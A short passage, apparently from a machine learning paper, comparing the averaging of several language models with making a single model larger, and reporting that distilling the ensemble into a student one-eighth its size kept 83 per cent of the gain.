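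In the ridgeless random features model, averaging many models and widening a single one lead to the same predictions in the limit. If the extrapolation is right, however, making one of these language models larger does not remove all of the error that averaging removes. Geiger and colleagues found the same with CIFAR-10 networks.

The gain from averaging includes both the main effect of the seed and its interactions with the training text, and separating them would mean training the same seeds on several different samples of text. Representing the averaged predictions does not require a very large model, since a single student model one-eighth the size of the ensemble it learned from kept 83 per cent of the gain.
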